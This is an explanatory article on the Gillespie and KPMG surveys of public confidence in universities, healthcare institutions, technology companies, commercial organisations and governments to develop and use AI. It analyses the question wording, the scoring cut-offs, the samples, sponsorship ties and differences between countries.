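# Which institutions the public trusts to develop and use AI, in the surveys by Nicole Gillespie and KPMG

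## How the surveys ask whom people trust with AI

Since 2020 Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust in organisations, has run a series of opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) with KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms. Most of the questions are about whether people use AI, rely on it or worry about it. One is about how much confidence they have in universities, companies, governments and other bodies to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public. The answers produce a ranking of institutions. How far readers can rely on that ranking depends on how the team worded the question, how it scored the answers and what it changed from one survey to the next.

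The first of the four surveys covered only Australia and was reported in *Trust In Artificial Intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis (2020). In 2021 the same researchers extended the work to the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, with more than 6,000 respondents across the five countries, according to the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The third survey took place in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, in 17 countries that the team considered leaders in AI within their regions. KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023) attributes the expansion to the need for a coordinated global approach to regulation. For the fourth, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and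 mid-January 2025. When comparing answers from the last two surveys, the relevant years are those of the fieldwork, 2022 and 2024, rather than those of the reports, 2023 and 2025.

### The question and its five answers

In 2024 respondents answered the question "How much confidence do you have in the following entities ... to develop and use ..." They rated five entities: universities and research institutions, healthcare institutions, big technology companies, commercial organisations (such as retailers and banks) and the government. The universities, healthcare institutions and government were those of the respondent's own country, but the companies could be from any country. A respondent in Chile, for example, rated Chilean hospitals but was probably thinking of American or Chinese firms when rating big technology companies.

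Each answer combines several judgments. The question covers both developing and using AI, though most hospitals and banks use AI far more than they develop it. The phrase about the public's best interests concerns motive as well as skill, so a person who thinks the government is well-meaning but clumsy and a person who thinks it is capable but self-serving could both choose "low". The answers also don't separate trust in an institution's handling of AI from trust in the institution generally. Someone who has little trust in the government to do the right thing and act competently, with or without AI, has an obvious reason to give it a low rating here too.

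The five possible answers are "very low confidence", "low", "moderate", "high" and "very high confidence". Gillespie and colleagues combine the bottom two into low confidence and the top two into high confidence, and report the middle answer separately as moderate confidence. Their usual headline figure is the share of people with at least moderate confidence.

Whether the middle answer counts as confidence greatly changes the result. In advanced economies, the richer of the International Monetary Fund's two country groups, 60 percent of respondents have at least moderate confidence in commercial organisations to handle AI well, but only 23 percent have high confidence. The other 37 percent chose the middle answer. Some of them may have no firm view, and the survey cannot distinguish them from people who considered the question and have only moderate confidence. It is better to read the two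 counts together than to rely on either.

Some of the survey's scales also had a "don't know" option. If at least 5 percent of respondents chose it, the team reports their share; otherwise, it excludes them and recalculates the percentages from the remaining answers. The published results for the confidence question show no "don't know" share, so either respondents did not have the option or fewer than 5 percent chose it. Either way, the effect on the results is modest, since removing 4 percent of respondents would raise a share of 77 percent to 80 percent.

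### Confidence in an institution and trust in AI systems

The same surveys separately measure trust in AI systems, which is easy to confuse with trust in the institutions that develop and use them. This measure has seven items about what respondents are willing to do, such as rely on information from an AI system, share information about themselves so that the system can perform a task, or simply trust such systems. These examples don't mention any institution. A person might refuse to give a chatbot any personal details and still expect the local university to use AI well.

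Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between confidence in institutions and trust in AI systems, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each measure therefore accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the other (0.54 squared), which is too little for either to substitute for the other.

The headline figures are also counted differently. Respondents count as trusting AI systems only if they answer above the midpoint of a seven-point scale ("somewhat", "mostly" or "completely" willing), but choosing the midpoint is enough to count as having at least moderate confidence. In advanced economies, 39 percent trust AI systems and 60 percent have at least moderate confidence in commercial organisations. Without the midpoint, the figure for commercial organisations drops to 23 percent, below the figure for AI systems. The items differ so much in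 content that neither comparison is really sound.

The trust items and the confidence question also differ in the kind of AI they refer to. Each respondent read a general definition of AI, adapted from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and then a description of one randomly assigned subject: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI systems in general. The trust items then referred to that subject, while the confidence question, in its published wording, refers only to "AI". But about a quarter of the respondents who rated healthcare institutions had earlier read about AI improving the diagnosis of cancer, which may have led some of them to give higher ratings. Comparing the four groups' answers would show the size of any effect.

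### Why the answers do not form a trend

In 2022, respondents also rated their confidence in defence forces and international research organisations, and they answered separately about developing and using AI and about regulating and governing it. The 2024 results include neither of those bodies and nothing on confidence in institutions to govern AI. In 2024, Gillespie and colleagues added healthcare institutions and gave examples of big technology companies: Apple, Facebook/Meta, Google/Alphabet, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent.

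Each change makes the two years harder to compare. People usually judge the items in a list against one another, so replacing the armed forces with hospitals may change how they rate, say, the government. The firms' names may also have affected the answers, but the published chart labels the category only as big technology companies, so it is unclear whether respondents saw the names. If they did, some will have reacted to Meta or Huawei in particular, and few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI before ChatGPT came out.

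Dropping the item on governing AI matters most for the results on governments. A person may doubt that the state can build a good AI system and still want the state, rather than the firms, to write the rules. In 2022 that person could answer the two questions differently, but the 2024 results record only the answer about building AI.

The mix of countries changed as well. Four of the 17 countries in the 2022 survey were emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa), compared with 17 of the 47 in 2024. People in emerging economies tend to report more confidence, so a simple average across countries would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. If confidence in an institution were 50 percent in every advanced economy and 70 percent in every emerging one in both years, the average would be about 55 percent in 2022 and 57 percent in 2024. Following a single country avoids this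 problem, but the differences in wording and in the list remain.

Gillespie and colleagues also track other attitudes between the two surveys. Their table of changes covers 13 indicators, including willingness to rely on AI, worry about it and the perceived adequacy of current laws. It does not include confidence in institutions, so the 2024 ranking is best read as describing that year alone. To make the comparison fair, they use only the 17 countries that took part both times. They leave out respondents who were asked about generative AI, since that subject was new in 2024, and recalculate composite scores from items that were the same or nearly the same in both surveys. They treat the results as broad trends because different people answered each year.

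### Who answers

The panel company Dynata supplied the 2024 respondents from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Between 1,001 and 1,098 people took part in each country. The team chose the 47 countries for regional spread, for their standing in AI activity and readiness, and for variety in how responsibly they govern AI, so they are not a random sample of the world's countries.

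Within each country, the team tried to match the sample to official statistics on age, gender and region to within 5 percent, and mostly succeeded. The main problem was that too few people over 65 took part in eight countries. In Slovenia, they made up 11 percent of the sample instead of the expected 27 percent. The samples from China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population, and those from emerging economies generally included too many graduates. The samples could also differ from the population in characteristics the team didn't match. For example, everyone in an online panel uses the internet and has volunteered to fill in questionnaires there, which could affect their answers about digital technology.

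With about 1,000 people per country, a random sample would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points on a figure near 50 percent, and a gap between two countries would need to exceed 4 points to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Panel samples are not random, so these margins are minimums. Gillespie and colleagues use a stricter standard. They report a difference only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand, and if the grouping (by country, for instance) accounts for at least about 3 percent of the variation in answers. Latvia supplies about as many respondents as India, so a pooled figure is closer to an average across countries than to an average across people.

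Professional translators translated the questionnaire into the main language or languages of each country, and other translators translated it back into English so that the team could spot shifts in meaning. Respondents could answer in English if they preferred. The team removed respondents who finished implausibly fast, failed its attention checks, or failed one check and showed other signs of carelessness, such as giving the same answer to item after item. Back-translation guards well against mistranslated words but less well against national habits in answering, since people in one country may choose "very high confidence" more readily than people in another even when the translation is perfect.

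### A university and a consultancy behind the survey

KPMG has several ties to the research. The 2024 survey drew on a "Chair in Trust" partnership between the University of Melbourne and KPMG Australia, and on funding from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university. At the University of Queensland, Gillespie was KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust. Ali Akbari, one of the KPMG advisers to the 2020 survey, co-authored the 2023 report on 17 countries. The University of Queensland credited its own researchers with leading the 2021 survey in partnership with KPMG, whereas KPMG, on its web page for *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), credits KPMG Australia with leading the 2022 survey in collaboration with the university.

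Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the research for the 2024 survey independently. An advisory board drawn from universities and industry gave feedback during the work, but the team says it alone decided how to run the study and what to report.

A sponsor can influence a survey's questions and emphasis without altering the data. The University of Queensland's *Trust issues* (2021) describes the partnership's aim as helping organisations to restore and strengthen trust, and such advice is part of KPMG's business. The 2024 questionnaire accordingly has a block of items on measures that might make people more willing to trust an AI system. The results are not favourable to KPMG, however. Of the eight measures, assurance by an independent third party, the one closest to an accounting firm's trade, drew the least support, at 74 percent. Commercial organisations,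 which include KPMG, also do poorly on the confidence question in advanced economies.

The university's role deserves at least as much suspicion, because universities rank highest. Ethics committees normally require researchers to tell participants who is running a study, so respondents probably knew that a university was running the survey, and some may have rated universities higher out of politeness. Gillespie and colleagues also suggest that companies and governments could collaborate with universities in developing AI, which would benefit universities. None of this is evidence of bias, and healthcare institutions, which did not run the survey, also rank near the top. A better test would be to check whether universities still rank highest in surveys that no university runs.

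## Which institutions are trusted most and least

Universities and research institutions were trusted most in the 2024 survey, both in the 30 advanced economies and in the 17 emerging ones. The order of the other institutions depends on the group of countries and on whether a "moderate" answer counts as confidence. The table shows the percentages that Gillespie and colleagues report for each institution, and the last column adds the moderate and high answers.

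| Institution | Economies | Low | Moderate | High | At least moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | Advanced | 15 | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| | Emerging | 12 | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| Healthcare institutions | Advanced | 22 | 37 | 41 | 78 |
| | Emerging | 20 | 33 | 47 | 80 |
| Big technology companies | Advanced | 36 | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| | Emerging | 16 | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Commercial organisations | Advanced | 40 | 37 | 23 | 60 |
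| | Emerging | 25 | 36 | 39 | 75 |
| Government | Advanced | 42 | 32 | 26 | 58 |
| | Emerging | 35 | 26 | 39 | 65 |

Each country supplied about 1,000 respondents, so weighting the two groups by their number of countries gives a rough figure for the whole sample. On that basis, about 86 percent of respondents have at least moderate confidence in universities, 79 percent in healthcare institutions, 71 percent in big technology companies, 65 percent in commercial organisations and 60 percent in government. Far fewer respondents have high confidence, and in advanced economies only universities reach half.

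### Government and commercial organisations at the bottom

In advanced economies, government comes last on the team's usual measure, which combines moderate and high confidence. Government scores 58 percent (32 percent moderate and 26 percent high), and commercial organisations score 60 percent. On high confidence alone, commercial organisations come last, with 23 percent to government's 26 percent.

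The reversal happens because opinion about government is more divided. More people gave government one of the top two answers than gave one to commercial organisations, and more also gave it one of the bottom two. Subtracting the low-confidence share from the high-confidence share gives −16 for government and −17 for commercial organisations. With roughly 30,000 respondents, even a gap of 2 or 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but such small gaps in opposite directions don't justify calling either one the least trusted. In emerging economies, government is more clearly last. It ties with commercial organisations on high confidence, at 39 percent, but 35 percent of people have low confidence in it, compared with 25 percent for commercial organisations.

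The cut-off can also create a false trend between surveys. In their 2020 headline figures for Australia, Gillespie and colleagues counted only the top two answers and reported that 24 percent of people had confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI. Another 37 percent chose the middle answer. Adding them brings the figure to 61 percent, close to the 60 percent for advanced economies in 2024. Comparing the 2024 figure with the original 24 percent would wrongly suggest that confidence had more than doubled.

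### Big technology companies in emerging economies

The 2024 report's heading for these results says that people have most confidence in universities and healthcare organisations. That is true of the whole sample and of advanced economies, but in emerging economies big technology companies rank second. There, 84 percent of people have at least moderate confidence in technology companies, against 80 percent for healthcare institutions. The gap is wider for high confidence, at 55 percent to 47, so the ranking doesn't depend on the cut-off. Technology companies are only 3 or 4 points behind universities on both measures.

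People in emerging and advanced economies differ mainly in their confidence in companies, a difference that combined averages hide. Confidence is higher in emerging economies by 20 points for big technology companies, 15 for commercial organisations, 7 for government, 3 for universities and 2 for healthcare institutions.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the 2024 survey, reports that the greater confidence in industry remains after the researchers control for age and education, so the surplus of graduates in the emerging-economy samples doesn't fully explain it. Part of the explanation may be that people rated their own country's hospitals but technology companies from anywhere, so a weak health service would lower only the hospitals' score. The published figures can't show how much this matters.

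### Developing AI and governing it

In the 2022 survey, respondents had slightly less confidence in most institutions to govern AI than to develop it. Across the 17 countries, 82 percent had at least moderate confidence in universities to develop AI, and 79 percent had at least moderate confidence in them to govern it. For technology companies, the figures were 71 and 66 percent.

A larger difference appears in the 2020 Australian survey, in which Gillespie and colleagues asked both questions about governments. The percentages below again combine moderate and high confidence.

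| Institution (Australia, 2020) | To develop and use AI | To regulate and govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 86 | 82 |
| Defence | 81 | 77 |
| Technology companies | 67 | 55 |
| Federal government | 65 | 68 |
| State government | 64 | 63 |
| Commercial organisations | 61 | 52 |

Trust in technology companies was 12 points lower for governing AI than for developing it, and trust in commercial organisations was 9 points lower. This makes sense because a company that governs AI is partly governing itself. Trust in the federal government was 3 points higher for governing. People trusted it slightly less than technology companies to develop AI, but 13 points more to regulate it. The 2024 results leave out governing, so they probably show governments in the role where they compare least well with companies.

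People may also want a government to regulate AI even if they have little confidence in it. In 2020, 66 percent of Australians thought the government should regulate AI, but only 32 percent had high confidence in the federal government to do so, and 30 percent had little or none. In 2024, 69 percent of respondents across the 47 countries agreed that government or existing regulators should regulate AI, although about 40 percent had low confidence in their government to develop and use it. Gillespie and colleagues treat this low confidence as something governments need to address if they are to use AI in public services.

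Defence organisations did nearly as well as universities in the earlier surveys. In 2022, 77 percent of people had at least moderate confidence in them to develop AI and 76 percent to govern it. In Australia in 2020, they came second for developing AI, with 51 percent of people reporting high confidence. They came first for governing it by one point, 46 percent to 45, though people rated the "Australian Defence Forces" as developers and "security and defence agencies" as regulators.

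The team has not updated the defence result since 2022. The question was also broad, so someone who expects the armed forces to act in the country's interest could give a high rating without having any view on autonomous weapons or AI that selects targets. The result shows how people regarded the institution in 2022, and it would be a mistake to cite it as public support for a particular military use of AI.

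### Why universities do better than companies

In the 2020 survey, Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people doubt companies' motives. They asked Australians whether organisations innovate with AI for financial reasons, such as cutting labour costs and raising revenue, and whether they do so to benefit society. People could agree with both. For commercial organisations, 76 percent agreed that there was a financial motive and 35 percent that there was a social one. The figures were 67 and 44 percent for government, and 57 and 44 percent for non-profit organisations. The 2021 survey also found that people in its five countries thought organisations used AI mainly for financial gain.

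This explanation fits the low scores of companies, but it doesn't account for the whole ranking. The published results on motives don't cover universities, so they don't show whether people think universities are less interested in money. Government led commercial organisations by 9 points on social motives (44 percent to 35), but by only 4 points on confidence to develop AI. Something else must be lowering confidence in governments, perhaps doubts about their competence or a distrust of politicians unrelated to AI.

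Doing research isn't enough to earn an organisation the public's trust. In 2020, 55 percent of Australians had high confidence in national universities to develop AI, but only 35 percent had high confidence in independent research organisations, almost the same as the 34 percent for technology companies. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the gap, since 10 percent of people gave no rating of independent research organisations or said they didn't know, compared with 3 percent for universities. Universities may benefit from a general reputation that less familiar research institutes don't have.

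Gillespie and colleagues point out that most people's experience of AI is with products from technology and commercial companies, the organisations they have less confidence in. That experience includes the products' failures. Few people have used an AI system that a university built, so they have had little chance to be disappointed by one.

Experiments can better test the explanation from motives, because they can change only the institution. Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2022), in *Motive perception pathways to the release of personal information to healthcare organizations*, told 204 Americans about a planned database of health records for AI research on Covid-19. A random half read that a university hospital was building it, and the rest read that a pharmaceutical company was. People thought the company was more self-interested and somewhat less altruistic than the hospital, though the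 difference in altruism fell just short of statistical significance. Both differences were clear in a second experiment with 330 people.

People who thought the request was altruistic were more willing to share their data, and those who thought it was self-interested were more inclined to give false information. In the first experiment, perceived altruism accounted for about 43 percent of the difference in willingness to share between the hospital and the company. The 43 percent figure is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the institution but only measured how people saw its motives. People who already disliked sharing data might have judged the motives more harshly.

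The second experiment also varied whether the appeal for data stressed the benefit to other people or to the person giving the data. Respondents saw the company as clearly more self-interested than the hospital when the appeal stressed the benefit to others, but the difference almost vanished when it stressed their own benefit. Soellner and Koenigstorfer suggest that an appeal to the public good doesn't match what people expect of a profit-making company. If the same holds for AI more widely, a technology company could make people more suspicious by advertising its benefits to humanity.

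### Whether confidence in a university carries over to its partner

If people doubt companies but trust universities, companies might gain trust by working with universities. Gillespie and colleagues suggested such partnerships in 2020, for governments as well as companies, and the team repeated the suggestion with the 2024 results. The suggestion relies on people extending their trust in a university to its partner, but they might instead start to doubt the university because of the partner.

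No published rating covers a company and a university developing AI together. The closest is a 2022 question about governing AI, in which 75 percent of people had at least moderate confidence in a partnership of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, compared with 66 percent for technology companies alone and 79 percent for universities alone.

The 2020 survey asked about an "AI partnership", probably the same kind of body, and the results were less encouraging. In Australia, 27 percent of people had high confidence in the partnership to govern AI, compared with 25 percent for technology companies and 45 percent for universities. Another 28 percent had low confidence in it, about halfway between the 43 percent for technology companies and the 15 percent for universities. Including academics seems to have reduced low confidence much more than it raised high confidence. The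 more favourable 2022 figure also counts people who chose the middle answer, where a partnership of this kind would gain most.

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether people's trust in research depends on who conducts it, using food research instead of AI. The researchers described a planned study of the health effects of trans fats to 526 Americans and randomly varied who would carry it out. The study could involve one or more of four partners, in all 15 possible combinations: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the partners would conduct the research.

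Purdue alone scored 5.17 and Kellogg's alone 3.64. Together they scored 4.23, which is 0.59 points above Kellogg's alone and 0.94 below Purdue alone. Each combination had only about 30 to 40 respondents, so the averages over all 15 combinations are more reliable. On average, including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points. Including Purdue raised it by 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 627 people, asked about genetically modified grain and had similar results. Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points, and including Purdue raised it by 0.18, which again could be due to chance.

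The Union of Concerned Scientists was the one partner that raised the rating in both experiments, by 0.41 and 0.27 points. The partnership in the 2022 survey question included civil society groups as well as academics, so those groups may account for some of its 75 percent. If they do, a company that partnered with a university alone would score lower.

Besley and colleagues also asked 222 people to comment on a partnership in their own words. Of the 120 whose partnership included Kellogg's, 69 percent described the company as a problem, often because it stood to profit from the findings. Only 30 percent thought the other partners might keep it in check, though people were generally more hopeful about Purdue in that role than about the agency or the campaigners. The comments suggest that a university's name does little to reassure people unless they believe the university can overrule the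 company.

Patients in Germany made an even sharper distinction between institutions when asked who could have their data. In *Attitudes of Patients With Chronic Heart Failure Toward Digital Device Data*, a survey of about 105 people, 92 percent were willing to share data from their digital devices with state-run research institutions and 33 percent with private ones. The figure was also 33 percent for joint projects between state-run institutions and private corporations, perhaps because a company would end up with the data in either case. The sample is small, and sharing medical data is a more personal decision than rating an institution in a questionnaire. But a university that shares patient records with a technology company to develop AI could meet the same reaction, and it has more public trust to lose than the company does.

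## How confidence differs between countries and what goes with it

Universities rank first in both groups of countries, but confidence in governments and technology companies varies widely between countries. In 2024, the share of people with at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI ranged from 33 to 90 percent across the 47 countries. For big technology companies, it ranged from 46 percent in New Zealand to more than 90 percent in five countries. Confidence in universities varied less. Even in the United States, where it was lowest in the 2022 survey, more than 70 percent of people had at least moderate confidence in them.

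The table sorts the countries that Gillespie and colleagues single out in the 2024 results.

| Result in 2024 | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 67 percent have low confidence in government | Czech Republic, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, United States | Argentina, Colombia, Hungary, Romania |
| 65 to 90 percent have at least moderate confidence in government | Norway, Singapore | China, India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
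| 46 to 60 percent have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies | Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, New Zealand, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | – |
| Over 90 percent have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies | – | China, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia |

Confidence in technology companies is higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but confidence in government differs little between the two groups. At least half of people have low confidence in government in nine of the 30 advanced economies and four of the 17 emerging ones, which are similar proportions. The countries named for very high confidence in technology companies are all emerging economies, and those named for very low confidence are all advanced. The five countries with very high confidence don't account for the whole difference. If they averaged 93 percent, the other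 12 emerging economies would still average about 80 percent, well above the 64 percent for advanced economies.

Confidence in government had already differed between countries in the same way in the 2022 survey. Gillespie and colleagues published short profiles of the 17 countries, with figures that cover both developing and governing AI. In South Africa 52 percent of people had low confidence in the government, as did 49 percent in the United States, 47 percent in Japan and 45 percent in the United Kingdom. In China 99 percent had at least moderate confidence in theirs. The share of people with confidence in each institution ranged from 87 to 98 percent in India and from 81 to 91 percent in Singapore.

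South Africans did not rate every institution low. Between 90 and 92 percent had at least moderate confidence in technology companies, about the same as in universities. Japan and South Korea, both advanced economies, also rated technology companies highly in 2022, at roughly 80 percent or more, so the division between rich and poorer countries doesn't fully explain the differences in confidence. People there may have been thinking of Japanese and Korean firms.

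Low confidence in government sometimes goes with a preference for other regulators. In 2022, 54 percent of South Africans wanted the government or existing regulators to regulate AI, while 71 percent favoured regulation by industry. In Japan the figures were 55 and 61 percent. The British had about as little confidence in their government as the Japanese had in theirs, but they preferred regulation by government to regulation by industry.

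### Australia and the United States

Australians and Americans have similar doubts about technology companies but differ in their confidence in government. In 2022, between 79 and 81 percent of Australians had at least moderate confidence in universities, international research organisations and the defence forces. Low confidence was far more common for businesses, at 41 percent for commercial organisations and 37 percent for technology companies.

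In 2022, 63 percent had at least moderate confidence in technology companies, compared with between 46 and 60 percent in 2024. The 2022 figure also covered governing AI, a role in which Australians had rated technology companies lower in 2020. Dropping that role should have raised the score, so the fall may be real. It may also come from the change in wording, if respondents in 2024 saw a list that included Meta and Huawei.

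Australia isn't among the 13 countries where half or more of people have low confidence in government. In *The Australian Story*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report that 80 percent of Australians expect the government and existing regulators to oversee AI, though only 30 percent think current laws and safeguards are adequate.

The United States is the only country in the table with low ratings for both government and big technology companies. Its universities and healthcare providers also rate below the average for advanced economies. In KPMG's *The American Trust in AI Paradox* (2025), 76 percent of US workers trust universities to develop and use AI in the public's interest, and 72 percent trust healthcare providers. The averages for advanced economies are 85 and 78 percent, although those cover all adults, not only workers.

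KPMG also reports that 43 percent of US workers have low confidence in "commercial and government", which seems to conflict with the global report's figure of at least half for government alone. The 43 percent may be an average of the two institutions. In 2022, the figures were 39 percent for commercial organisations and 49 percent for government, an average of 44. Leaving out people without jobs could also have changed the result. The global figure is safer to cite for the American government.

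The timing of the 2024 survey makes the American result harder to interpret. Fieldwork began in November 2024, the month of the presidential election, and ended before the new president took office. An American asked about "the government" could have been rating the outgoing administration or the incoming one. The team raised a similar issue about Brazil in 2022, where it had collected the data before an election that changed the government.

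### General trust in institutions

General trust in an institution, whether or not AI is involved, is the main explanation for these differences. In the 2022 survey, general trust in government correlated with confidence in government on AI at 0.80 to 0.82. For the other institutions, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.70.

The two measures therefore share about two-thirds of their variation for government, and between 30 and 49 percent for the other institutions. General trust in the government alone predicts most of the variation in people's answers about the government and AI.

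The true overlap could be even larger, because people don't answer survey questions perfectly consistently. If people asked either question twice gave answers that correlated at 0.85, the correlation between the two questions would be at most about 0.85 even if they measured exactly the same attitude, and the observed 0.81 would be close to that limit. But the overlap could also be smaller than it looks, because people answered both questions in one sitting, and someone who tends to choose high ratings would do so on both.

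On either view, people's answers about government and AI largely reflect their opinion of government in general. That isn't unreasonable, since few people know how their government uses or regulates AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 11 percent of people in the United States and about 10 percent in Australia were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. Someone without that knowledge can only rely on a general opinion of the government. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a particular AI programme has gone wrong, and a government that improved its AI systems might not see its score rise.

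The lower correlations for other institutions mean that judgments about AI itself could matter more there. This is plausible for technology companies, because many people have used their AI products. It also fits the results from Nigeria and Egypt, which are among the countries most confident in technology companies but are not named among those with high confidence in government.

Melbourne Business School offers a different explanation for the gap between emerging and advanced economies. It suggests that AI brings greater relative benefits and opportunities to people in emerging economies, who may see it as a way to speed up economic progress. This fits the figures on use, as 80 percent of people in emerging economies use AI regularly, compared with 58 percent in advanced ones. It also fits Hungary and Romania, two emerging economies with comparatively low use of AI and low confidence in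 government to develop it, though general distrust of government could explain the low confidence by itself.

The correlations are across individuals, so they don't prove that general trust causes the gaps between countries. A direct test would compare people in different countries whose general trust in their governments is equal. If Americans and Norwegians with equal trust gave the same answers about AI, general trust would account for the gap between the two countries. Any remaining gap would need another explanation, such as the countries' records on AI or how people there tend to answer surveys.

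### Age, education and income

A country's score may partly reflect who answered the survey. Gillespie and colleagues find that younger people, graduates, people with high incomes and people with training in AI are more willing to trust AI systems. Income and AI training have the strongest effects. People with high incomes are twice as likely to trust AI systems as people with low incomes. Men and women do not differ on any of the main measures.

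The 2024 survey breaks down trust in AI systems and views of regulation by age, education and income, but not confidence in each institution. Of the two, views of regulation are closer to confidence in institutions. Among people with high incomes, 69 percent think existing regulation is sufficient, compared with 28 percent of those with low incomes. In the youngest group, 61 percent think AI needs regulation, compared with 79 percent of people aged 55 and over. A sample with too many young, well-off people would probably make a country's public look more satisfied with its institutions than it is.

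The samples from several of the most confident countries are skewed towards university graduates. In India, 87 percent of respondents have a degree, including 40 percent with a postgraduate one. The share of graduates is 82 percent in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, 78 percent in Nigeria, 76 percent in China and 74 percent in Saudi Arabia, compared with 44 percent in Australia. Men also make up 68 percent of the sample from the United Arab Emirates, though this matters less if men and women answer alike.

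Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 percent of a country's graduates and 75 percent of its other adults have confidence in technology companies. If graduates were 15 percent of adults, the true figure would be 78 percent, but a sample with 87 percent graduates would give about 92 percent. An error of 14 points could change the order of many countries, but it would not close the gap between India and New Zealand.

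The team checked for this by comparing countries again using analysis of covariance, which estimates what each country's average would be if all the samples had the same mix of ages and education levels. The differences between countries, and between the two economic groups, remained statistically significant and large enough to matter.

The adjustment works only if the less educated people in the sample resemble those outside it. About 1 percent of the Indian sample, or roughly ten people, had no more than lower secondary schooling. These people had joined an online panel and completed a long questionnaire, so adjusting the results cannot reliably show what the hundreds of millions of Indians with little schooling think.

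The check also leaves out income, which had a stronger effect than education on the team's main measures. The team acknowledges that online samples in emerging economies also tend to be richer than the population. Controlling for income would not be simple, because respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale from the lowest income group to the highest, and a person in the middle group in Nigeria may be much poorer than one in Norway. Even so, controlling for it would show whether the gaps between countries shrink among people who consider themselves equally well off in their own country.

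### Whether people answer candidly

Even a representative sample can give misleading results if people are afraid to say what they think. In a state that punishes criticism, "very high confidence" in the government is the safe answer, and respondents cannot be sure their answers are untraceable. Both surveys asked about confidence directly, so the scores from China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could reflect caution as well as real confidence.

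The Chinese figure of 99 percent in 2022 is one reason for this suspicion, since only about ten people in a sample of 1,000 expressed low confidence. But near-unanimous answers also occur on questions that carry no political risk. In the same survey, 98 percent of South Koreans expected AI to bring a range of benefits. Chinese respondents were also willing to express negative views of AI itself, with 45 percent saying they were worried about it and 33 percent either unwilling to trust it or unsure.

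Caution can't explain all of the high scores for government either, because Norwegians also gave high scores and can criticise their government freely. It explains confidence in technology companies, at least foreign ones, even less well. The Chinese score for government warrants the most scepticism. It was no higher than 90 percent in 2024, after the team had changed the wording and the panel company, so the near-unanimity of 2022 was not a fixed feature of Chinese opinion.

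Researchers can measure concealed opinions with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on any single statement. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have confidence in the government to use AI in the public's interest". If the first group agrees with 2.2 statements on average and the second with 2.9, about 70 percent of people agree with the sensitive one. If 90 percent had agreed when asked directly, the 20-point difference would estimate the share of people who had hidden their doubts. Adding such a list to the questionnaire in a few countries would show how much of the gap between China and, say, Japan is a difference in opinion rather than in willingness to admit doubts.

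### What confidence in institutions predicts

People who have more confidence in institutions to develop and use AI are more likely to accept AI (a correlation of 0.52) and to use it (0.40). Gillespie and colleagues compared this confidence with other possible influences in a statistical model built from the answers of 46,524 people.

The model combines related questions into four factors: knowledge of AI, expected benefits, perceived risks and an "institutional" factor. It then estimates how strongly each factor predicts trust in AI systems when the other three are held constant. The institutional factor is the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62. If two people differ by one standard deviation on that factor and are alike on the rest, the model predicts that their trust will differ by 0.62 of a standard deviation. The coefficients are 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge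 and −0.08 for perceived risks.

The model also has a second stage, in which trust predicts acceptance of AI with a coefficient of 0.43. The institutional factor has a direct link to acceptance of 0.17 and an indirect link through trust of about 0.27 (0.62 × 0.43), for a total of 0.44. The total for expected benefits, calculated the same way, is 0.32. The institutional factor still ranks first, but its lead over expected benefits is much smaller for acceptance than for trust.

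The institutional factor combines confidence in institutions to develop and use AI with the belief that current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI safe. The figure of 0.62 is for the two combined, so it doesn't show how strong a predictor confidence in institutions would be by itself.

The 2022 country profiles suggest that the two opinions should be treated separately. The table shows the 12 countries whose profiles allow an exact figure for government.

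| Country (2022) | At least moderate confidence in government (%) | Think current safeguards are sufficient (%) | Willing to trust AI systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 99 | 74 | 67 |
| Finland | 73 | 25 | 16 |
| Estonia | 71 | 38 | 26 |
| Brazil | 70 | 52 | 56 |
| Netherlands | 69 | 32 | 29 |
| Israel | 67 | 37 | 34 |
| Canada | 64 | 28 | 32 |
| Germany | 63 | 39 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 55 | 30 | 34 |
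| Japan | 53 | 13 | 23 |
| United States | 51 | 30 | 40 |
| South Africa | 48 | 44 | 57 |

Across these countries, belief in safeguards correlates at 0.86 with trust in AI systems. The correlation for confidence in government is only 0.29, and it becomes negative without China. Finns have more confidence in their government than people in any other country in the table except China, but they trust AI systems least. South Africans have the least confidence in their government but trust AI systems more than anyone except the Chinese.

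The figures do not support the idea that people would trust AI systems more if they had more confidence in their government. However, twelve countries are too few to settle the question, and a pattern among countries may not hold among the people within them. Government is also only one of the institutions in the model.

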